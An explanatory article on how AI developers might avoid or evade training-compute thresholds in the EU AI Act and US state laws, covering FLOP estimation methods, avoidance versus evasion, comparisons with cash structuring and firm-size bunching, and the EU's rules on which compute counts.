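# Gaming of training-compute thresholds in AI regulation

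## Training compute and the legal thresholds based on it

A training-compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial-intelligence (AI) model above which a law imposes extra duties on the developer, such as notifying a regulator, testing the model for dangerous abilities and reporting serious incidents. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 operations, and US state laws set theirs at 10^26. Because the duties depend on a single number, a developer could try to game the threshold by keeping that number low while still producing a highly capable model. How far this can succeed depends on what the number measures, how the developer determines it and what each law requires above the threshold.

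### What training compute measures

The AI models these laws address are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed structure called an architecture. In training, a computer feeds the model data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the model's predictions. A language model, for instance, learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each adjustment takes many multiplications and additions on numbers that can have a fractional part. One such calculation is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in its training.

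FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's rating to the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI. It can perform 312 trillion operations per second, so a week at that speed comes to 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

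Developers train models in stages. The first and largest training run is pre-training, in which the model acquires general abilities from a huge and varied body of data. Post-training follows, with fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples and reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and strengthens the behavior that scored well. After release, the model uses further compute to generate each answer. Thresholds on training compute do not count this inference compute.

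In 2024 Heim and Koessler estimated that fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Post-training methods could raise a model's capabilities by as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Reinforcement learning has since taken a larger share of developers' compute budgets, so the 1% figure is out of date for new models. It still matters which stages a law counts, because post-training can improve capabilities by much more than its share of compute suggests. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, whereas the EU AI Act counts cumulative compute, including activities meant to raise a model's capabilities before deployment.

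### Why compute stands in for capability

Researchers who train models of different sizes find regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and loss, a measure of the model's error on data it did not see in training. When a developer increases compute along with parameters and data, loss falls along a smooth curve. This is why developers have kept increasing compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

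Regulators care less about loss than about whether a model can, for example, break into a computer network or help someone build a weapon, and such abilities follow compute less closely than loss does. According to the same article, early versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then improved sharply. Some researchers regard such jumps as artefacts of scoring, because a test that gives credit only for fully correct answers makes steady improvement look sudden. A counterargument is that full correctness is often what matters in practice, as with a self-driving car that either crashes or does not. Either way, compute is a fair guide to a model's general level but does not reliably predict when a particular ability will appear.

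Scaling-law curves are smooth around 10^25 and 10^26, so a model trained just under either threshold will differ very little from one trained just over it, other things being equal. The legal consequences, however, change abruptly at the threshold.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes two common methods of estimation. The first starts from the hardware:

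C = N · L · H · U

Training compute in FLOP is C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is their running time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reach in practice. In one of the Commission's worked examples, an image generator's documentation lists 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, so N · L is 720 million chip-seconds. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, C is about 1.1 × 10^23, which the Commission rounds to 10^23.

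Utilisation (U) is the least certain term in this formula. Chip-hours appear on invoices and peak speeds on data sheets, but U depends on how well the software keeps the chips busy, and the 50% used here is an assumption. At 40%, the same chip-hours would give 8.6 × 10^22.

The second method starts from the model, and for many language models it reduces to

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The factor of 6 reflects roughly two operations per parameter when a token passes forward through the network to produce a prediction, and about four more when the correction passes back. For a language model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the Commission calculates 6 × 1.7 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12, or about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. The shortcut suits large "dense" models, in which every parameter takes part in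 processing every token. Other designs need their own count.

Because the formula multiplies size by data, a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. In two other examples from the annex, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, while one with only 600 million parameters took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. One reason the Commission gives for using compute is that a single threshold can replace separate ones for model size and quantity of data.

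Providers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions.

### The European thresholds

The EU has two compute thresholds, which differ in legal weight. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. It helps to decide whether a model is a "general-purpose AI model", which the Act defines as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A model meets the Commission's indicative test if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets this test but is not a general-purpose model, because it does only one thing, and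 a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it turns out to be broadly capable.

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from some of these requirements.

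The higher line is in the Act itself. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model whose cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP carries a presumption of "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and with it the classification as a model with systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model that lies below the line. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, an unofficial copy of that provision, lists what the provider of a systemic-risk model owes on top of the ordinary duties:

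- evaluation of the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour;
- assessment and mitigation of systemic risks at Union level;
- tracking and reporting of serious incidents;
- adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

A provider's first duty is to notify the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Article 52* text, it must do so without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition matters more in practice because developers reserve chips long before a large run begins. The Commission therefore expects a developer to estimate the cumulative total before starting pre-training and to notify at that stage if the estimate exceeds 10^25. A developer whose estimate falls short must keep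 monitoring its usage through training and for the rest of the model's life. In the notification, the provider gives the compute figure to two significant digits and explains how it reached that figure.

A provider whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks, chiefly by showing that it is not among the most advanced. The provider bears the burden of proof, cannot use its safety measures as an argument, and must keep meeting its duties while the European Commission decides. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. A developer slightly over the threshold with an unremarkable model therefore has a lawful way to seek relief from the duties without adjusting its compute count.

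Failing to notify the Commission is a worse option, at least on paper, because the Commission can designate the model anyway, and the duties then run from the moment the model first qualified. The European Commission's *Article 101* text allows fines for intentional or negligent infringement of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes EUR 500 million. Supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request is a separate ground for a fine.

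These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has had the power to fine providers only since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it says its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. It reserves fines, and orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, for cases where dialogue is not enough.

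The 10^25 threshold has faced pressure to change almost from the start. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), drawing on an internal note, listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission had still not committed to updating it, although tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act. The Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets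 the threshold at 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*).

### The American thresholds

The first compute threshold to take effect anywhere was set by US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, which covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Heim and Koessler write that a company had to tell the government about any such training it was conducting or planning, report how it protected the model's weights against theft, and share the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). The order also set a threshold for the capacity of computing clusters, in operations per second, and merely possessing a cluster above it was enough to be covered.

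In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made this reporting quarterly. The rule had not been finalized when President Trump took office in January 2025 and revoked the order it was based on.

California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced in February 2024, used compute to define the models it covered, and it counted a covered model as a new one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers above that threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a new model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with large revenues must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same threshold.

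The EU threshold is a tenth of California's. Training compute of 3 × 10^25 FLOP is therefore three times the EU threshold but less than a third of California's. A developer that wants to sell in both places has to track both thresholds, and will reach the EU one first.

### The case for a first filter

Compute is a crude proxy for danger, as defenders of thresholds acknowledge. Heim and Koessler argue that regulators cannot inspect every model closely, so they need an easy way to choose which ones to examine, and that compute has the most useful set of properties of the available measures.

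A threshold based on training compute can be applied early, because a developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take before it starts. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until it is on the market. Anyone with the inputs can also calculate compute easily, and a cloud company that rents out the chips could confirm the figure without learning the developer's trade secrets. Because the cost of training rises in proportion to compute, a high threshold covers a few well-funded developers and exempts universities, small firms and individual researchers.

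Heim and Koessler accept that direct estimates of risk or evaluations of capability would be better indicators of danger, but these are harder to obtain and come later. Compute should therefore act only as an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should alert the regulator to the model and require the company to examine it properly, and the results should determine which precautions are necessary. The EU scheme mostly follows this pattern, with notification, evaluations and a right of rebuttal.

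In a 2024 paper, computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute tracks risk well enough to serve as a regulatory threshold, and warned that any fixed figure may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she asks too much of an initial filter, which need not measure risk precisely if a more precise assessment follows. Their argument works well against the objection that a threshold catches harmless models, since the later assessment can screen those out after their developers do some paperwork. It is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, because a model below the threshold never reaches the later assessment unless the regulator has another way to trigger it.

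Heim and Koessler think training compute is fairly resistant to gaming, because a developer who cuts compute to get under a threshold will generally get a less capable, and so less risky, model. Avoiding the threshold this way would not undermine the law. But they say the relationship between compute and capability holds "for a given model architecture and training algorithm", so it may not hold when a developer changes the method or spends the same operations where the law does not count them.

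### A run of 1.5T

To compare the ways around a threshold, suppose that a developer wants the capability it would get from one ordinary training run of 1.5T, where T is the threshold in force (10^25 FLOP in the EU or 10^26 operations under the state laws).

In the EU that means 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. By the second formula, a dense model with 100 billion parameters would reach it after training on 25 trillion tokens. By the first, reaching it would take about 3,900 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at half their peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second. The FLOP, token and chip counts are ten times larger under the American laws.

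If the developer goes ahead as planned, it notifies the Commission before the run begins and takes on the duties of Article 55. The 30% allowance does not bring the run down to the threshold, because an estimate that understates a true 1.5T by the most the guidelines tolerate is still about 1.15T. To get down to the threshold, the developer has to remove 0.5T, a third of the planned operations, from the count. If it does so by training less, it gives up part of the capability it wanted.

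## Avoidance, evasion and efficiency, and who has a reason to stay below

A developer that planned a run of 1.5T may end up declaring less than T through avoidance, evasion or ordinary efficiency. In avoidance, it arranges its training so that the true count stays below the threshold, and makes no false statement about it. In evasion, it crosses the threshold and hides this with a false count or silence. In ordinary efficiency, it uses less compute because it found a more efficient way to reach the capability it wanted, for reasons that would have held even if the law had no threshold. Avoidance and evasion are gaming when the developer's aim is to escape the legal duties, but efficiency never is.

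A developer's true compute count is enough to identify evasion, because an evader is over the threshold and has concealed it. The count can't distinguish avoidance from efficiency, because in both cases the developer is truly below the threshold and has the same paperwork, and the only difference is why it trained as it did.

### Three cases

A developer might plan a run of 1.5T, consult its lawyers and cap the run at 0.95T, which in the EU is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the count is right, the developer owes no notification and has not lied, so this is avoidance. It is also gaming, because the developer made the cut to escape the duties. The developer has given up more than a third of the operations it planned and has little room left, because the EU total is cumulative. If the 0.95T covers only pre-training, the model will cross the threshold once post-training uses more than about 5% of the pre-training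 compute.

A developer that uses 1.2T and reports 0.9T is evading the threshold if it knows the true figure. The Commission tolerates a 30% margin in estimates, so a reported 0.9T covers a true figure of up to 1.17T, just short of 1.2T. If the true figure were 1.15T, the report would be inside the margin, and an investigator would have to ask whether 0.9T was the developer's best judgement or whether it had chosen its assumptions, especially about utilisation, to reach that figure. Choosing assumptions for that purpose is evasion, even though the result looks like an imprecise estimate. A developer that gets the figure wrong through carelessness is not evading the threshold, but it may still be fined, because the Act covers negligent as well as intentional infringements.

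OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, outperformed the earlier GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks although it probably took less compute to train. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the compute behind AI models, argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that extra compute had begun to improve models more in post-training than in pre-training. Most language models had previously used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new techniques for "reasoning models", which work through a problem in intermediate steps before they answer. With these techniques, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and a developer could cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold for the same performance.

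In Epoch AI's rough illustration, GPT-4.5 might have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Newer methods could reach the same overall performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the effect rests on limited data and that the effect varies by benchmark.

This does not explain why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time, and scaling post-training on a large model needs many experiments and a lot of high-quality data. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and regarded this as "a big disaster". A smaller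 model is also cheaper to run, although Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered.

All of these reasons are technical or commercial, so on this account GPT-5 is a case of efficiency. The account is an outside reconstruction and cannot rule out that someone at OpenAI also considered regulation, but regulation is not needed to explain the choice. Although the final training run shrank, OpenAI's overall research and development compute budget grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this compute in 2024 and, based on projections, about $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, which relies on media reports, most of the 2024 compute went to experiments, and the rest went to final training runs and serving users.

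### Proving intent

GPT-5 would be much harder to classify if post-training had been the better use of compute and OpenAI's lawyers had also pointed out that a smaller run would not require the company to file a notification. The natural test is whether the developer would have made the same choice without the threshold. An outsider can rarely tell, because developers often revise their compute plans and almost any revision has a credible technical reason.

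Documents can establish intent in some cases. If a developer cut a planned run from 1.5T to 0.95T the week after a legal memo, with no new experimental result in between, that would be strong evidence of avoidance. But legal advice is often privileged, and a careful developer will not put other evidence of intent in writing. Because intent can be proved only occasionally, it is a poor basis for deciding which models a regulator examines.

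The EU threshold does not depend on motive. The compute count decides whether the presumption applies, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold for its capabilities, whatever the reason for its size. Intention or negligence matters when the Commission fines a provider, but a provider that really stopped at 95% of the threshold has not breached the duty to notify. Motive is essential only under a rule that treats deliberate avoidance as a breach in itself, as some anti-avoidance clauses do. The best-known American example comes from banking.

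### The analogy with cash structuring

Banks in the United States must file a report with the government on any cash transaction of more than $10,000. A customer with $18,000 in cash could deposit $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Thursday without triggering a report. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived entry in its manual for prosecutors, drug traffickers laundered money by splitting transactions this way, and several federal appeals courts did not regard the practice as a crime. Congress made it a crime in October 1986.

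The offence is now section 5324 of title 31, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*. It applies to anyone who acts "for the purpose of evading" the reporting requirement and who does any of the following:

- causes a bank not to file a report that it owes;
- causes a bank to file a report with a material omission or misstatement;
- structures a transaction, or helps to structure one.

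The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the conduct is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The ban on misstatements covers conduct close to reporting 1.2T as 0.9T. The ban on structuring applies even to people who have said nothing false and whose deposits are each lawful on their own, so it makes a kind of avoidance a crime.

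In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a divided U.S. Supreme Court held that a purpose of evading the bank's report was not enough to convict a customer of structuring, because the statute punished only "willful" violations. Prosecutors had to show that the defendant knew structuring was illegal, and few investigations had gathered that kind of evidence. According to the Department of Justice, many pending prosecutions collapsed and people already convicted filed large numbers of petitions. Congress removed the willfulness requirement in September 1994, and prosecutors have since had to prove only the purpose of evading the report. A rule against compute structuring would probably be unusable if the regulator had to prove knowledge of its illegality. Even if the rule required only a purpose of escaping the threshold, the regulator would still have to prove that purpose.

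The analogy is useful for a developer that divides a 1.5T project into pieces and treats each as a separate model, but much weaker for one that stops at 0.95T. A bank customer who splits $18,000 into smaller deposits still has $18,000 in the account, whereas a developer that caps its run has trained less and has a weaker model. Whether a developer can recover the full capability from compute it has divided up is a technical question with no counterpart in banking.

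Few people also have any reason to make a row of $9,000 deposits except to avoid a report, but developers have many other reasons to train smaller models, as the GPT-5 case shows. Inferring intent from the pattern works tolerably well for cash, but for training compute it would wrongly implicate many efficient developers.

The most damaging difference is that a bank reports cash it sees and has no stake in hiding, whereas AI developers count their own operations. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the EU, US and UK approaches and found that all of them rely on self-reported figures, with no independent technical means of checking that the figures are accurate or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run. Cloud companies could come to play a role similar to the bank's by helping to detect split workloads, but they do not do so under the present thresholds.

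Financial regulators can also lower a reporting threshold where they expect people to evade it. In September 2026 the Treasury's financial-crimes unit renewed an order that lowers the threshold to $1,000 for certain money-services businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico. The order also encourages these businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions to stay below the lower threshold (National Law Review, *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*, 2026). The general $10,000 threshold has not changed for decades, but PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* reported that the Treasury was considering raising it to relieve small banks. Europe is having a similar debate about its 10^25 threshold, much sooner after setting it.

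### What staying below is worth

Most developers would rather have fewer legal duties, but whether they will give up capability to avoid them depends on what each option costs. Economists have a standard way to model this choice. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) models a firm that faces extra costs once it passes a certain size. The firm compares its profit at the largest size that escapes the rule with its profit at the size it would otherwise choose, minus the cost of the rule.

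The same comparison works for a training run. Let V(C) be the value to the developer of a model trained with C operations, p the price of one operation, and K the cost of complying. Stopping at T is the better choice if

K > V(1.5T) − V(T) − 0.5pT

The right-hand side is the value added by the last 0.5T of training, minus its cost. This is small for a developer whose ideal run is only slightly larger than T, because the last operations are barely worth their cost, so even a modest K will change the decision. For a developer whose ideal run is 30T, the corresponding figure is so large that no plausible K will change the decision.

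The price p can be estimated roughly. The 1.5T run in the EU took about 3,900 H100 chips for 90 days, or 8.4 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $17 million. Under the American laws, a 1.5T run costs ten times as much. The assumed price is consistent with California's SB 1047. The version that legislators passed covered a model only if it had used more than 10^26 operations and the compute had cost more than $100 million, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $112 million.

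The compliance cost, K, is harder to estimate. The Article 55 duties call for evaluators, security staff and an incident-reporting system, and the cost depends on what the developer already does. For illustration, suppose K is $5 million per model.

| Run | Approximate compute cost | $5 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5T in the EU | $17 million | 29% |
| 1.5T under the US state laws | $170 million | 3% |
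| GPT-4.5 pre-training (Epoch AI) | $200 million | 2.5% |
| Grok 4, from xAI (Epoch AI) | $500 million | 1% |

Even if the $5 million figure is off by a factor of several, compliance would still take a larger share of a smaller company's costs than of a frontier laboratory's. For a frontier laboratory, compliance adds little to the cost of a run, and it is tiny next to the $9 billion that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's research compute in 2025. For a smaller company with a run slightly over 10^25, it could be a large part of the project's cost.

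Being above the threshold also exposes information about a developer. Early notice to the Commission reveals its plans, and California's reporting duties reveal its safety incidents. Some companies will mind this exposure more than the expense. The EU's maximum fine is also proportionally larger for small firms, because it never falls below EUR 15 million, which is 15% of a year's sales for a company with a turnover of EUR 100 million. The prospect of a fine discourages evasion but not honestly stopping at 0.95T, so it pushes companies worried about fines towards avoidance.

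The value of a better model is a reason not to stay below the threshold. Frontier laboratories compete on capability, and one that kept its runs below 10^25 would no longer be competing at the frontier. They also tend to use efficiency gains for larger runs. A year before OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would soon stop being a small part of training compute, and any further increase would mean a larger total. Epoch AI acknowledges that shortages of good data or training environments could slow this down.

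Growth in training compute also limits how long avoidance can last. The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. A developer that stopped at 0.95T this year would need 4.75T next year to keep pace. It could delay the duties by one generation of models, but then it would have to accept them or fall behind.

Public statements by large developers fit this picture. In May 2023, Sam Altman and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a threshold of capability "or resources like compute" as a starting point for governing very powerful AI, and Microsoft wrote that a compute threshold might be the best option available for deciding which models to regulate. These statements are weak evidence of what either company would do with a model near the threshold, because they came before any law attached duties to one and because large companies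 can easily support a rule that costs them little. France and Germany, by contrast, wanted a higher EU threshold to help local firms. The developers with the most reason to stay below are those whose planned total is between about T and 2T, who do not need to lead the field and have no compliance staff yet.

### Bunching at other thresholds

If companies hold back to stay under a legal threshold, there should be unusually many of them just below it and unusually few just above, a pattern economists call bunching. The best-studied case is French labour law, which places many duties on firms with 50 or more employees, including a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan.

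Garicano and colleagues used the tax returns of French firms from 1995 to 2007, with about 200,000 manufacturing firms in their main sample. Firm sizes normally follow a power law, a smooth curve with many small firms and steadily fewer large ones. In France the curve has a bulge that starts at around 46 employees and peaks at 49, then dips just above 50 and continues at a lower level than before. The US curve has no bulge at 50. From the size of these distortions, Garicano and colleagues calculated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that the economy lost output worth 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

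Their employee numbers were the ones that firms had declared. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, used payroll records, where errors carry heavy fines, to recalculate each firm's size by the definition on the tax form. The spike at 49 disappeared, and many of the firms declaring 49 employees turned out to have more. At most sizes, about half of firms declared fewer people than the payroll showed, but at 50 employees the share jumped to about 70%. Firms with 50 employees became more likely to leave out exactly one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, a pattern that sloppy record-keeping would not produce.

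Misreporting was easy because the headcount on the tax form did not affect the tax a firm owed and inspectors had no reason to check it. It also worked. The share of firms with an active works council, or trying to elect one, rose from about 25% to 60% where the declared number passed 49, so in practice a firm's duties depended on what it declared. Garicano and colleagues had also tried payroll data. They reported a less distinct jump there and similar cost estimates, so the two teams disagree about how much real restraint remains. The staircase is hard to explain as anything but deliberate, and it suggests that much of the French bunching is evasion. Declared figures that cluster just below a threshold show that the threshold matters to people, but a second, independent measurement is needed to tell whether they changed their behaviour or only their paperwork.

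Reporting duties also produce bunching. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2024), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, studied US disclosure and governance rules that apply once a company's public float, the market value of its shares in outside hands, exceeds a threshold. They compared the distribution of companies around thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, 2021) before and after each rule took effect. Companies bunched below several of these thresholds. Ewens and colleagues inferred a total compliance cost of 4.1% of market value for the median public company.

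*Estimating Firms’ Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* gives a competing estimate. It looks only at the $75 million threshold and reports no detectable bunching before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules, a modest amount from 2003 to 2009, and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. Its author doubts that the burden is as large as people claim, but concedes that bunching does not measure compliance costs directly, because nobody can observe what it costs a company to manage its float. An AI developer, by contrast, can stop a training run at any point, so it can stay below a compute threshold very precisely, but it gives up capability by doing so.

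### The evidence for AI

There is no comparable distribution for AI models. Counts of models above the thresholds rest largely on outside estimates. Bertuzzi's April 2026 forecast was that tens of models would soon pass 10^25, and the number above 10^26 is necessarily smaller. Garicano and colleagues drew their curve from 200,000 firms, but with a few dozen models spread over several orders of magnitude, five just below a threshold could be bunching or chance.

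In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Transformer reports that each GPT model had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that a GPT-5 on the same path would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, which puts GPT-4 at about 10^25. Most leading models of the period therefore probably fell between the EU threshold of 10^25 and the American one of 10^26. Epoch AI's explanation, as for GPT-5, is that developers had found better returns in post-training and in smaller models that were quicker to experiment on. The pattern could also be read as developers gathering under 10^26, but the timing favours Epoch AI's explanation. Much of the period had passed before the EU duties applied or California enacted its law, although the 2023 executive order had already used 10^26.

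Developers rarely publish the figures that would show whether models cluster just below a compute threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that among the companies then releasing reasoning models, only the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods and how it allocated compute. They based much of their guidance on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies. Notifications under the AI Act go to the Commission, not the public. The Act provides for a public list of models with systemic risk, but that list would not show how many models fall just below the threshold.

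Outside estimates are too imprecise to fill the gap. When Garicano and colleagues simulated their French data, the bulge at 49 employees was visible with a typical measurement error of about 16% but almost impossible to see with errors of about 65%. Even the 30% error that the Commission allows providers would blur a cluster at 0.95T into the models on either side, and outsiders who must guess at chip counts, running time and utilisation will often do worse. The missing figures are also unlikely to be missing at random, since a developer that deliberately stopped just short of a threshold would have more reason than most to keep its total private.

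Testing for avoidance would require independently checked compute totals for models on both sides of the threshold, from before and after the duties took effect. Until those data are available, neither the lack of visible bunching nor the discovery of a few models just below 10^25 would be evidence of whether developers are avoiding the thresholds.

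## Which operations count towards a model's total

Even independently checked totals are of little use if developers count different operations. Besides the main training run, developing a modern model involves experiments, tests, generating training data with other models, and using separate models to score its answers. A threshold therefore needs a clear rule for which of these developers must include.

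Suppose the developer in the running example caps its pre-training at 0.95T. It also uses 0.15T to generate synthetic data (training data written by a model), 0.12T for reinforcement learning and 0.03T to train a reward model, which scores outputs during reinforcement learning. The whole project uses 1.25T, but under some counting rules the total is less than T.

### The general rule in the EU

Article 51 of the AI Act refers only to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for a model's training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, adds that the total includes computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". Its examples are pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. These are only examples, so a developer cannot exclude a new technique from the count merely because the recital does not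 mention it. Courts use recitals to help interpret EU law, but recitals create no duties.

In an annex to its guidelines, the European Commission turns the recital into a general rule that providers should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities, not only the operations that adjust its parameters. For the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates, so the same model can have a larger total for the higher threshold than for the lower one.

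The broader count makes a big difference for synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the operations used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the ten. By the 6 · P · D formula, generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it. If the generating model is as large as the one in training, generating the 100 samples takes more than three times as many operations as training once on the ten.

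Under the EU threshold, 0.15T is enough compute for a 100-billion-parameter model to generate about 7.5 trillion tokens. A developer that kept a tenth of those tokens, and counted only the compute used to generate that tenth, would add 0.015T to its total instead of 0.15T. A developer that buys its data may not know how many samples the seller discarded. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), a draft from the Commission department that supervises these rules, would let providers in this position use reasonable estimates if they documented their method.

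### What providers may leave out

The European Commission also lists compute that providers need not include, and warns that the list may change as the technology evolves. The European Commission's website still offered only the July 2025 version in late August 2026. The list covers compute for:

- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, which improve the model only through what people learn from them;
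- training auxiliary models, such as reward models;
- recalculating intermediate results to save memory;
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- training the parent model in distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs.

The exemption for research probably removes the most compute from a model's total. By outside estimates, experiments used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. If the Commission counted experiments, the total would reflect the company's overall research compute more than the compute used for any one model, and the company would have to divide its research compute among all the models that benefited.

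The exemption depends on how the developer uses the work. If engineers run a small trial to choose a setting for the main run, the trial stays out of the total if they note the result and delete the weights, but counts if they start the main run from those weights. This is because the Commission includes the training behind any existing weights that a developer builds into its model. The AI Office's draft relied partly on timing and excluded research, testing and smaller runs done before the large pre-training run. Under the final rule, a developer gains nothing by doing work early, but an auditor has to find out what the engineers did with the results.

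Failed experiments are hard to tell apart from discarded samples. A developer that tries a method of generating data, finds the results useless and discards them all need not count the compute, but one that generates 100 samples and rejects 90 must count the compute for all 100. A developer that generates ten batches with slightly different instructions and trains on the best one falls between these cases. The Commission counts rejected samples because the developer needed them to obtain the ones it kept. By that reasoning, all ten batches count if the developer generated them in order to choose among them, even if it calls the other nine failed experiments.

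The exemption for public synthetic data is broader than the Commission's reason for it, which is that such data may be indistinguishable from other public data. That is a good reason to exempt a company that collects text from the internet and cannot tell which parts a model wrote, but it does not apply to a developer that generated the data itself, which can estimate the compute and would recognize the data. The exemption covers both, so a developer could apparently drop 0.15T from its total by publishing its own synthetic data, though this would share the data with its competitors.

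The Commission gives no reason for excluding the compute used to train reward models, even though they contribute to the capabilities of the models they help to train. Developers can use one reward model to train several models, and the Commission may have thought it impractical to divide its compute among them. The exemption covers only the compute for training the reward model. The operations it performs when it scores the main model's answers are part of reinforcement learning and seem to count under the general rule.

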